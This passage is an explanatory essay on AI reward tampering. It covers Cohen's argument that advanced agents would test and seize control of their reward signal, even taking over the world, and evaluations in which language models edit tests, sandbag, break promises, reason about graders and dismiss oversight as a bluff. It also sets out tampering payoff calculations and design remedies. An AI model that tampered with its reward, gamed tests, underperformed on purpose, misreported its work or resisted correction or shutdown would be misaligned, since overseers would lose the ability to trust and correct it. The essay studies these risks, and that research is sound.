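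The third assumption is that the agent doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one before testing them. Cohen argues that an agent doing difficult work in the real world must already understand cameras, computers and wires, so it needs little extra detail to represent the hypothesis that reward follows the camera. This is plausible for an agent that favors short descriptions. But a trained neural network has its own inductive biases, and we can't determine from argument or past rewards how it would weigh the two models. Cohen says that whether the assumption holds may depend on the agent and its environment.

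The fourth assumption is that the agent gives up little reward by running the experiment. Using a card gives up almost none, and Cohen expects a brilliant agent to be able to find a similarly undemanding test in most situations. The agent might not even need a deliberate experiment, because ordinary faults could refute the distal model. Suppose the digit-reading program once mistakes an 8 for a 3, and the agent can see the box through a window as well as through its reward camera. It will find that it received 0.3 while the box showed 0.8, which contradicts the distal model.

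If all four assumptions hold, the agent runs the test, receives the number on the card as its reward, and drops the distal model. From then on, it tries to maximize the number its camera sees. The same reasoning applies without a magic box. In the Oxford article's example, the agent gets a reward when its camera detects a human smile, and it experiments by gluing a photograph of a smiling person to the camera.

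### When testing pays

Suppose the box has been showing 0.6 and the agent has 1,000 steps left. Setting up the card takes one step, in which the agent earns nothing. If the proximal model is right, the agent can then show its camera a 1 at every remaining step and gain 0.4 each time. If the distal model is right, it goes back to earning 0.6. With p the agent's probability for the proximal model and n the number of steps left after the test,

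net gain from testing = p × 0.4 × n − 0.6.

| Probability of the proximal model | Steps left after the test | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 999 | 39.4 |
| 0.1 | 4 | −0.4 |
| 0.001 | 999 | −0.2 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 399.4 |
| One in a billion | 999 | −0.6 |
| One in a billion | 4 | −0.6 |

The last row resembles an example in the interview, where Cohen says that an agent shouldn't bother to test a billion-to-one hypothesis if it cares about only five more rewards. The agent breaks even when n = 1.5/p, which is 15 steps for a probability of 0.1, 1,500 steps for 0.001, and 1.5 billion steps for one in a billion.

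An agent that plans far enough ahead should therefore test the proximal model even if it is much less plausible than the distal one. Under a prior like AIXI's, a proximal model ten bits longer than the distal one has about a thousandth of its weight, but an agent with a few thousand steps left should still test it. Each additional bit doubles the number of steps needed to make the test worthwhile.

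These figures apply only if nobody reacts to the card. Suppose people may notice it and switch the agent off straight after the test. Without the test, the agent expects a total reward of 600. With the test, it expects 639.4 if people leave it running and nothing if they switch it off. A 7% chance of being switched off lowers the expected total with the test to about 595, so the agent should leave the camera alone.

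The calculation also assumes that the agent can use what it learns. If the agent could hold up the card once but never again, refuting the distal model would gain it almost nothing. So even if the first four assumptions hold, the test is worthwhile only if the agent expects to control its signal for long enough to gain more than it loses by testing.

### Chess programs, labeled counterexamples and edited memories

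Programs have played chess at a superhuman level for years, and none is known to have investigated where its reward comes from. Cohen replies that the third assumption fails for them. A program that knows only chess can describe its reward as "1 for winning." To describe the alternative, it would also have to describe a planet, a computer that simulates the game, and a physical process that could record a win that never happened. If this longer description took even 100 extra bits, testing the alternative in the example above would need about 2 × 10³⁰ steps. A chess program would also struggle to run the experiment, since it can only choose moves. Chess programs therefore give no reason to expect that an agent that has to understand computers and people to do its job would also fail to investigate its reward.

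One of the interviewers suggests teaching the agent the difference. During training, people could sometimes hold a card in front of the camera and use some signal, such as a button connected to the agent's program, to tell the agent that the reward doesn't count. The distal model stays the same, and the proximal model becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless somebody has pressed the button." The revised proximal model fits the new data as well as the distal model does. An agent that accepted the revised proximal model would have a reason to control the button as well as the camera.

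Suppose the designers go further and type in the box's actual number whenever the card is up. The agent then receives 0.6 while its camera sees 0.2, which refutes the hypothesis about the camera. But the typed number also has to reach the agent, so the hypothesis about the wire still fits. The same is true of any other correction, because it has to arrive as a signal, and a hypothesis about signals can account for it.

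Counterexamples can still make the proximal model less plausible by making it longer. Cohen would like people to investigate whether such methods could build a strong enough bias against it. If the two models started with equal weight and each new kind of counterexample added five bits to the proximal model, six kinds would reduce its relative weight to about one in a billion. This works only if no short rule covers all six, and "Reward is whatever arrives in the memory cell" may be such a rule.

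The other interviewer asks why an agent clever enough to defend its camera against comets wouldn't just rewrite its own memory, which would be easier. Cohen answers that if the agent sets its reward cell to 1 and does nothing else, people will notice that it has stopped working and shut it down. Ten steps at a reward of 1 before the shutdown are worth far less than the 600 it would earn by carrying on as before. Changing the cell helps only if the agent can also stop people from changing it back, which is the same problem it faces in controlling the camera.

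Erasing its record of low rewards wouldn't help the agent either, because no hypothesis that fits its experience predicts more reward from forgetting. The agent also wouldn't want to edit its own code to make itself believe the distal model. If the proximal model might be true, an agent that could no longer consider it might miss a lot of reward.

### Hypotheses in which someone simulates the agent

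An agent with a card can test hypotheses about the camera because it can reach the camera. Other explanations of its rewards might be impossible to test by experiment. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of these explanations would get surprisingly high weight under the universal prior (also called the Solomonoff prior), which is AIXI's rule of giving shorter programs more weight. A later essay, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, restates his argument and adds examples.

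Christiano begins by considering how long a program must be to predict the output of a particular camera. A natural program would contain the laws of physics and then locate the Earth, and the camera on it, within the universe, which takes many bits. A program for some other universe with simple laws could be short, and if it ran for long enough, intelligent beings might appear in that universe. They might realize that somebody elsewhere was using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then reproduce the camera's data in a part of their universe that a short program would be likely to read out. That program would fit all the past data, and the beings could decide what it predicted next.

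Christiano thought it plausible that such programs hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's weight, a share he considered absurdly high. AIXI's programs also generate its rewards, so one of its hypotheses would be that its reward depends on what these beings choose to send. Like the hypotheses about the camera and the wire, this one fits every past reward.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* accepts that the universal prior is malign in this sense and looks for remedies. In one example, people ask a predictor what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. The beings could predict accurately until that question, then give a false answer that served their own purposes.

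One reply is that the beings couldn't know how to influence the program's output. The program has one set of rules for running their universe and another for what it outputs. The beings can't discover the output rules from inside the universe, and for every program that outputs a 1 in some situation, there is an equally short one that outputs a 0. They could infer at most that the output has matched somebody's data so far. If they wanted that to continue, their safest course would be to carry on as they were. This seems a strong objection to the idea that they could plant a specific false answer, at least if the prior treats all output rules alike. The objection is weaker if some ways of reading output from a universe are much simpler than others, as Christiano assumed.

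In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) discuss six arguments that they believe are flawed, including Christiano's, which they call "the Cartesian Demon Argument". Their paper is about programs that learn to imitate people, so its conclusion doesn't directly cover agents that maximize reward.

No physical system can use the exact universal prior, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to a trained network. Even an agent that took the hypothesis seriously would have no equivalent of the card. It could only consider which actions the simulators might reward, and unless the hypothesis favored some actions over others, it would not change what the agent did.

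### Securing the signal

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that acts to make its camera record a 1. Cohen and colleagues need two more to conclude that this would end in catastrophe. The fifth is that an agent with a wide enough range of actions probably has some way to secure its signal against everyone who might interfere, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably discover it. Cohen equates securing the signal in this way with taking over the world. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a weaker opponent, in this case humanity, at any game it is possible to win.

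The agent would go so far because, although a card in front of the camera already gives it the maximum reward, the card might not last. In their article in The Conversation, the researchers point out that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person could damage the camera. Suppose the agent could raise the probability of receiving full reward for the next million steps from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If a failure would mean losing all million rewards, the improvement adds 0.9 to its expected reward. That is a tiny fraction of the total, but with its reward already at the maximum, the agent has nothing better to do with its resources. It could always use more energy to make the camera a little safer, and people need some of that energy to grow food.

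This step depends on the agent planning far ahead and losing no reward for the energy it uses. Cohen acknowledges that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave this way.

One of the interviewers asks whether the argument needs the proximal model, since an agent that believed the distal model might also worry about being switched off and seize power. Cohen agrees that it might, but with a perfect box it could raise its reward only by making the world better. If the reward came from a person reporting their satisfaction, an agent with the distal model would have to consider that a takeover might not satisfy the person, while an agent with the proximal model would need only the report.

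Cohen doubts that other advanced agents could keep such an agent in check, because an overseer that also wants to control its own reward has no reason to refuse a more capable agent's offer to secure maximum reward for both. Two equally capable agents could make the same bargain, since a defense against comets would protect both their cameras. Cohen expects that if designers gave one agent the goal of thwarting the other, the balance between them would collapse as soon as either gained an advantage. These arguments depend on the overseers also satisfying the first four assumptions, so they don't apply to an overseer that has no interest in its own reward signal, or one whose reward no such offer could affect.

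The other interviewer objects that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agrees that it is hard. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he defines "sufficiently advanced" as capable of taking over the world. He doesn't expect human-level AI to pose this danger, except by helping to create something more advanced.

In the essay, Cohen also estimates how likely each of the six assumptions is to fail among very advanced agents whose developers do not try to avoid the assumptions. He deliberately chose figures that favor survival.

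| Assumption | Share of such agents for which it fails | Cohen's probability that it fails for at least that share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Forms hypotheses as well as people do | 5% | 10% |
| 2. Plans rationally under uncertainty | 40% | 40% |
| 3. Finds the proximal model comparably plausible | 35% | 25% |
| 4. Can experiment cheaply | 30% | 30% |
| 5. Has a way to secure its signal | 10% | 15% |
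| 6. Prevails over weaker opponents | 1% | 5% |

Even if an assumption fails for 35% of agents, it still holds for the other 65%, and a single agent for which all six hold could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Cohen puts the probability that every such agent violates at least one assumption at only 10%. After accounting for other ways humanity could survive, such as laws that prevent anyone from building these agents, he estimates a probability of at least 39% that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. These figures are one researcher's judgments, and no experiment has measured any of them. They show that he finds the argument most open to doubt in its assumptions about planning, plausibility and how much an agent gives up by experimenting.

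Cohen says in the interview that he doubts less capable agents would cause similar trouble on a smaller scale. An agent that tampered with its reward signal and couldn't keep people from stopping it would lose its future rewards, so a rational agent in that position would leave the camera alone. Good behavior from an agent that people can still switch off is therefore weak evidence about which model of reward it has.

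## Whether trained systems represent and pursue their reward

Cohen's argument concerns an agent that chooses its actions to maximize the number it receives. AIXI does this by definition, whereas a trained neural network's aims result from a training procedure that uses rewards to adjust its weights. The network might aim at its reward, at the task, or at something else that was correlated with both during training.

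### What a reward does to a network

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that agents trained by reinforcement learning generally will not come to want reward above all else. In a policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE, a reward makes the actions that preceded it more likely by strengthening the computations that produced them. This process doesn't require the agent to think about reward. In Turner's example, a person presses a reward button each time an AI puts trash in a can. While the AI works, its network recognizes trash and directs the AI toward it, so the reward strengthens those computations.

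If the AI later learns about the button and considers pressing it, it judges the plan with its existing network, which past rewards have shaped to put trash away. Pressing the button puts no trash away. It would also reinforce the decision to press, and an AI that kept pressing the button would collect less trash. An AI that understood this would have a reason not to press it. Turner thinks most people avoid short-circuiting their own reward systems for a similar reason.

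Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest return apply only if the agent tries every action often enough. Suppose the AI puts trash away half the time for a reward of 1, does nothing the other half for a reward of 0, and presses the button once in a million choices for a reward of 10. In a common kind of policy, the average update to an action's score is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for putting trash away, and 0.000001 × (10 − 0.5), or about 0.00001, for pressing the button. Training could easily end before the AI presses it once. However, a single accidental press would produce a large update toward pressing again. Turner accepts this and recommends keeping the button away from the AI until it can understand what pressing it would do.

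Turner disputes the common argument that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. On Turner's account, training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an AI gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but few people make that their aim. *Physics of RL* describes an extreme case, in which a model gets high reward by memorizing a table of good actions for every training environment and has no concept of reward at all.

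Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. AIXI fits this definition, but he expected that trained agents generally would not.

Turner has since changed part of the argument, which assumed that an agent would learn about reward only after training had given it other aims. In 2025, he acknowledged that language models already know a good deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and have learned stories about AIs that seek it. A thought such as "what will the grader accept?" can therefore occur in the first training episodes, and training will strengthen it if answers that include it tend to score higher. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a language model into a reward optimizer.

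### Cohen's replies

Cohen gives two replies in the Hear This Idea interview. One is that an agent facing new tasks must treat some observation as evidence of its goal. Turner's AI can do the same job every day out of habit, but habit isn't enough for Cohen's example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. That agent has to judge how well it is doing from something it observes, and the obvious candidate is the reward. It then needs a view about what the reward is evidence of, and the distal and proximal models are two such views.

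This seems right for agents that learn new tasks by trial and error and can see their rewards. It is less clear for language models, which usually learn what to do from written instructions. They often don't see the reward, because the training program uses it to update their weights after they finish the task. But instructions are also observations, and they leave a similar ambiguity, because doing what the user meant and producing what the grader would accept nearly always earn the same score during training.

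Cohen also replies that an agent is unlikely to get very high reward without aiming at it. Suppose a model trains on 100,000 kinds of task, and on 2,000 of them the grader rewards something other than what the instructions intend. A model that always does the intended task gets full reward on 98% of them. To get full reward on the other 2%, it can learn 2,000 exceptions, or it can learn to work out what the grader rewards. The second is a single strategy that also works on new tasks. How much this matters depends on how often graders make mistakes and how varied the mistakes are. With a perfect grader, a model that aimed at reward would get no more reward than one that did the intended task.

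### Agents that predict their own reward

Turner wrote mainly about model-free agents. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, considers agents that learn to predict their rewards and plan with those predictions. He argues that such an agent generally won't make plans to get reward as such. Its predictions attach to concepts in its world model, such as candy or a stubbed toe. When a reward differs from the prediction, a simple rule adjusts the value of whatever the agent had in mind at the time. The agent then plans to bring about the things it values. If it has a concept of the reward signal, that may become one of them, but it competes for credit with everything else.

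The order in which the agent learns concepts affects this competition. Suppose candy always brings a reward of 1, and the agent predicts reward by adding up the values of the concepts it has in mind. After enough candy, the candy concept has a value of 1 and the prediction is correct. If the agent then learns that a certain signal in its brain accompanies each reward, the signal gains no value, because the prediction error is already 1 − 1 = 0. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". If the agent had known about the signal from the start and had updated both values at the same rate, each would have reached 0.5. Language models may be closer to this second case, since they know about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

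Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive for reward, where the agent wants more reward, all else being equal, from a strong one, where it wants only reward. If either appears, he expects it to be the weak kind.

Byrnes and Cohen disagree most clearly about plans that the agent has never tried. Suppose an agent values pressing a red button and knows that a wire behind the wall connects the button to its reward. On Byrnes's account, the agent uses its present values to judge a plan to break the wall and short the wire, and it may see the plan only as damage. If it did short the wire once, the reward would change those values and it would want to do it again. Cohen's agent considers the hypothesis that its reward depends on the wire, and knows that testing this hypothesis might increase its reward. The outcome therefore depends on whether the agent tracks its uncertainty about what determines its reward.

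| View | If graders reward something users don't want | If the agent could take control of its reward signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turner | It follows whatever aims and habits past rewards strengthened | It usually leaves the signal alone, unless training has rewarded it for tampering |
| Byrnes | It may lean toward the graders, but weighs this against other things it values | It might or might not, depending on which concepts got credit |
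| Cohen | It follows the graders | It tests what its reward depends on, and takes control if that pays |

### Three explanations for a model that cheats

Suppose a language model has to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests, and the model edits the tests instead. This edit could have any of three causes. The model may be pursuing reward, because it expects a grader to run the tests and score the result. It may have a habit of exploiting tests, which worked in training and no longer involves thinking about a grader. Or it may be trying to complete the task, having taken "make the tests pass" literally.

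Most reports of cheating don't separate these explanations. METR, an organization that tests AI models, describes increasingly clear cases on its own tasks in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* (2025). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a June 2026 METR evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same supporting software. Some of the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. Plain task completion explains this poorly, unless the model regarded passing the hidden tests as the task, while both of the other explanations fit.

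Cheating also affects METR's measure of ability, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. Suppose a model completes 45% of eight-hour tasks honestly and passes another 10% by cheating. Its horizon is above eight hours if the evaluator counts cheating as success, and below eight hours otherwise. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on this choice, and METR did not consider its figures robust.

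In an August 2026 investigation of an incident in July, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated to understand how their evaluation was scored. This is consistent with pursuing reward, but an agent could also want to know how it was scored because it was unsure what would count as completing its task.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid environments originally built for conventional reinforcement learning agents. The models scored well on the reward they could observe but badly on a hidden measure of safety. They had no training on these tasks, so practice can't explain the result, though habits from earlier training might. The result is weak evidence that the models were pursuing reward in particular, since a model honestly trying to do well would also have missed an objective nobody had told it about. According to the paper,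 even some of the apparently safe behavior came from misunderstanding the task.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, examines what else changes when a model learns to cheat. As Højmark and colleagues describe the study, rewarding unintended behavior in training made models misbehave more on prompts unlike those they had trained on. A narrow habit of exploiting tests wouldn't spread this way. Pursuit of reward doesn't fully explain the spread either, because a model pursuing reward would misbehave only where it expected misbehavior to score well.

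If the training prompt permits the exploit, the wider misbehavior is less severe, though it can still occur. The rewarded action is the same either way, so the reward alone can't determine what the model learns from it, and this finding suggests that the model's interpretation of the cheating also plays a part.

### What models write about their graders

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so researchers can look for signs that a model is thinking about its grader. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) announced a set of tests, developed with the research organization Apollo Research, for models that pretend to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during a stage of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its capabilities and came before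 any safety training.

At the start of this stage, the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of such tests. By the end, it did so in 20.6%. The training included no alignment tests, so the model hadn't memorized how to respond to them. In tests of engineering ability, the rate stayed at zero.

In March 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on a broader category, "metagaming", which means reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model has been given. Metagaming increased on both alignment and engineering tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

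In another test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated. In one version, a score above a threshold would stop the developers from deploying it, and in the other, a score below that threshold would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where the model had an incentive to do badly. A fixed habit of mentioning evaluations would have appeared in both versions.

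Thinking about oversight did not always change what the model did. In a test where it could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, it reasoned more and more about oversight and reward as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it began. The effects of later training, including safety training, also varied widely:

| Test | Metagaming, before → after | Misaligned actions, before → after |
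| --- | --- | --- |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Falsifying records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The second row could mean that the model learned to be honest for good reasons, or that it still reasoned about oversight but stopped writing that reasoning down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. They also found metagaming in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT turns they sampled from ordinary use.

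The researchers reran some of the tests from Anthropic's November study on the o3 copies and found no misaligned behavior. Successful cheating had also remained very rare in that stage of training. A model can therefore start reasoning about its graders even if it has rarely cheated successfully and doesn't show the broader misbehavior that Anthropic found.

Turner notes that a sentence like "to get higher reward, I should do X" in a model's reasoning is ambiguous. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AIs. It may also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. Researchers can make some of these distinctions by classifying the reasoning more carefully. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the user claims to be one of the model's graders, and a second model records separately whether the reasoning mentions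 this claim, gives it as a reason to comply, or expresses suspicion of a test. Only giving the claim as a reason suggests that it affects the decision, and even then the model might have complied anyway.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* looks at actions in a deliberately simple setting. The instructions ask for one kind of number, odd or even, while a piece of data in the prompt hints that the other kind will earn the reward. The o3 copy from late in training followed the hint more often than the early copy or the released model. Several variations help to explain why:

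- When the researchers labeled the number in the hint "score" or "grade" instead of "reward", the model also followed it increasingly often as training went on. When they labeled it "cost" or "loss", it didn't. So it wasn't just acting on any conspicuous hint.
- When they wrote the hint in a programming language that is extremely hard to read, the late copy still decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it. That takes more than a reflex.
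- When they told the model that following the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want it to, the late copy followed it less, but still sometimes did.
- When they said that a human would review its reasoning if it disobeyed, it still followed the hint in some cases. Its reasoning often dismissed the threat as a bluff.

The idea that the model was simply trying to complete its task explains these results poorly, because the instructions specified the task. But the model may have doubted that the instructions were meant literally. It considered nearly every interpretation at length, and sometimes concluded that the developers secretly wanted it to find the trick.

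### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the developers' intent. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguish the two by changing the model's beliefs. They train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which claim that graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another. They train a second copy on documents that claim the reverse. If both copies write code in the style their documents say graders prefer, the model is sensitive to what it believes graders reward.

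The researchers chose this indirect design partly because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may recognize the test. One model decided to follow the users because it thought the graders would reward that. Describing only one party's preference doesn't work either. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style, and inferred that the leadership must favor it too. Giving the two parties opposing preferences prevents that inference.

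The researchers first checked the method on three models they had trained to please graders, leadership and users, respectively. In one short coding test, the model trained to please graders used a certain style 81 percentage points more often when the documents said that graders, rather than users, preferred it. The method identified the right party in all four coding tests for the models trained to please graders and leadership, but in only one for the model trained to please users. The researchers suspect that model's training hadn't worked well enough.

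They then tested four copies of o3 from the same stage of training as before. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with graders grew as training went on. Its choices between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

Another experiment put honesty in conflict with completing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it couldn't complete its coding task without the tool. The table shows the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

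| Copy of o3 | Believes graders reward completion and leadership wants honesty | Believes graders reward honesty and leadership wants completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that graders reward completion rather than honesty multiplied the early copy's odds of breaking its promise by about 2, and the late copy's by about 68. The late copy already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. Learning that graders reward completion hardly changed that rate, but learning that they reward honesty made it break the promise much less often. A test in which the model could falsify official reports gave a similar pattern.

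This is much better evidence for pursuit of reward than the cheating reports. A fixed habit of breaking promises wouldn't depend on what graders want. A model that only cared about completing the task wouldn't give it up in 91% of trials after learning that graders reward honesty, especially when it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. In this experiment, the late copy comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, since it usually gave up the task for what it believed would score well. But Turner's prediction is about models that try to influence the reward signal. The late copy acted on a belief about the grader's judgment, and the test gave it no way to alter the signal.

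Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat. Redwood rewarded the models whenever their code passed its tests, and both learned to edit the test files. For one choice of coding style, the average shift toward the graders' preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than editing tests, and had become more responsive to graders even on a harmless matter of style.

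Training on the documents may have affected more than the intended beliefs. The early o3 copy broke its promise less often after training on either set, perhaps because both made honesty more prominent. The late copy might also be better at absorbing or recalling what it is trained on, but the researchers checked several such explanations, and none accounted for the growth. The evidence on how the tendency changes over training comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and from copies that had received no safety training. It doesn't show how strongly the released o3 follows its graders.

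### Signs of grader awareness inside the network

A model may think about its grader without writing anything about it. Højmark and colleagues summarize two attempts by Anthropic to detect this from a model's internal activity. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. This shows that the network represents something about grading, but not that the representation affects what the model does.

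Anthropic probed Claude Fable 5 and found that the network represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader while the model worked, its behavior changed and it earned less reward, so the representation affects its choices.

That shows the model uses what it knows about graders, but not that it pursues reward. A programmer who wants to write good software would also do worse if something stopped them from thinking about what the tests will check. A more informative experiment would suppress the same representation in two sets of tasks, one where only correct work passes the tests and one where cheating also passes. If performance fell only in the second set, the model would seem to use the representation mainly for cheating. If it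 fell equally in both, the representation might simply help the model do its work.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Højmark and colleagues' method could distinguish all three explanations if researchers applied it directly to cheating. They would give a model coding tasks in which it can edit the tests, and vary what it believes about graders and users. The explanations predict different patterns:

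| What the model believes | Pursuit of reward | Habit of exploiting tests | Task completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graders reward edited tests; users forbid them | Edits | Edits | Doesn't edit |
| Graders penalize edited tests; users ask for them | Doesn't edit | Edits | Edits |
| Nobody will grade the work; users forbid edited tests | No reason to edit | Edits | Doesn't edit |

A real model might follow users in ordinary conversation but follow graders in coding tasks that resemble its training, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment in different settings.

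A model that fit the first pattern perfectly might still pursue the grader's approval rather than the number that reaches the training program. Cohen's argument depends on this difference. To test which one a model pursues, researchers could use documents to teach one copy that training uses the grader's original judgment, and another copy that training uses whatever number is in a certain file when the task ends. Each copy would then work in an isolated environment where it could change the file without changing the grader's judgment. A model that pursued approval would leave the file alone in both cases, one that pursued the number would change it only in the second, and one with a habit of tampering would change it in both. However, a model that predicted it would be caught might leave the file alone whatever it pursued.

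A model may also seek reward only to serve another aim, such as keeping training from changing it. While its graders have power over it, such a model behaves like one that wants reward for its own sake. The two should differ once the model believes that a score can no longer affect its training or anything else it cares about, since only a model that wants reward for its own sake would still have a reason to seek a high score. Asking the model about its aims doesn't work with the late o3 copy. According to a comment on the toy environment, almost any question that touches on reward sets off long reasoning about what the questioner wants to hear, which can support nearly any interpretation.

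## Designs that change what the agent infers or what it does about it

It is hard to tell whether a trained agent is pursuing its reward, so designers can try to build one that would gain nothing by tampering even if it were pursuing reward. Some designs change where the reward comes from, so that controlling a camera or a wire no longer raises it. Others limit how far ahead the agent plans or which actions it will try, or give it no reward to maximize.

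### Tracing an incentive to tamper

Causal influence diagrams help researchers check whether an agent has a reason to tamper. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) draw the agent's decisions as squares, the quantities it maximizes as diamonds, and everything else as circles. A solid arrow means one thing may directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

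Suppose a program on a nearby computer calculates the can-collecting robot's reward from the number of cans in a bin, and the robot can reach that computer. The diagram has a square for the robot's action, one circle for the cans, another for the program, and a diamond for the reward. Two paths lead from the square to the diamond:

- action → cans in the bin → reward
- action → reward program → reward

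The designers want the robot to raise its reward only through the path that runs through the cans, but it might also use the path through the program, by rewriting the program.

An agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from its decision to its reward. If no path runs through the program, the robot has no reason to change it, however capable the robot becomes. A path doesn't prove that the robot has a reason, because an arrow in the diagram means only that an effect is possible. For example, if the program already gave the maximum reward in every state, the robot would gain nothing by rewriting it.

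Some things, such as a map of where the cans are, affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions. The agent's only reason to influence them is to make them more informative.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent can push a diamond and two rocks into a goal area. People want the diamond there and not the rocks. At each step, the agent receives

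reward = (diamond weight × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal area).

At the start, the weights wrongly favor rocks. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the weights to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also change a weight itself by stepping on a certain tile. A standard agent sets both weights to +1 and collects everything.

Current-reward-function optimization is meant to prevent this. Schmidhuber proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. At step k, the agent judges every future state S by the reward function it has now, with weights θₖ, and not by whatever function it will have when it gets there:

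standard agent: maximize Σ R(Sₜ; θₜ)

current-reward-function agent: maximize Σ R(Sₜ; θₖ)

Changing the weights later can't raise the second sum directly. But later weights still determine what the agent will do later, which affects the states it reaches. An agent that takes this into account will try to keep its present weights, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as though it will always follow its present weights has no reason to avoid the user. It accepts the correction and collects the diamond. If the goal area has room for all three objects, the rewards per step at the end are:

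| Agent | What it does | Reward it receives | Reward under the intended weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Sets both weights to +1, collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, anticipates changes | Avoids the user, collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignores changes | Lets the user correct it, collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore such changes, while some versions of Sarsa anticipate them. This fits the off-switch test described earlier, where Q-learning left the switch alone and empirical Sarsa disabled it.

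Ignoring future changes to its reward function makes an agent easier to correct but worse at planning. It may spend many steps moving rocks into the goal area, then move them out again after a correction it could have foreseen. It also does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents. It has no reason to change the function itself, unless the function affects the world through something other than the agent's actions. For example, if people or other agents could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

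The design also leaves the inputs to the reward function unprotected. In Cohen's example, where a camera films a box that rates the world, the present function reads the digits in the camera's image. It would assign a reward of 1 to a plan to hold up a card with a 1 on it, so the agent still has a reason to fool the digit-reading program, even though it has no reason to rewrite it.

### Computing reward from beliefs

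Model-based rewards address this second kind of tampering. They build on Hibbard's model-based utility functions, and Everitt and colleagues call them belief-based rewards. The reward function takes the agent's beliefs about the world as input, instead of the latest observation. An agent that holds up a card knows it did so and still believes that the box shows 0.6, so its reward stays at 0.6. Observations still matter because they keep the agent's beliefs accurate.

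In a second version of the diamond example, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A reward function that counts diamonds in the image rewards the agent for doing this, but one that counts the diamonds the agent believes are in the goal area doesn't.

Belief-based rewards remove the ambiguity that Cohen's argument depends on. The designers specify which part of the agent's world model determines the reward, so they choose between the box and the camera before the agent starts.

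To do that, they have to find where the model represents the box. A learned belief state is a list of unlabeled numbers whose meaning can change during training. Suppose a model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and after retraining represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old encoding would now reward the opposite behavior. An agent that anticipated this might try to prevent the retraining, while one that ignored future changes would have no reason to. Even if the encoding never changes, the reward function may assign the wrong reward to some unusual beliefs, and the agent could gain by seeking out situations that produce them.

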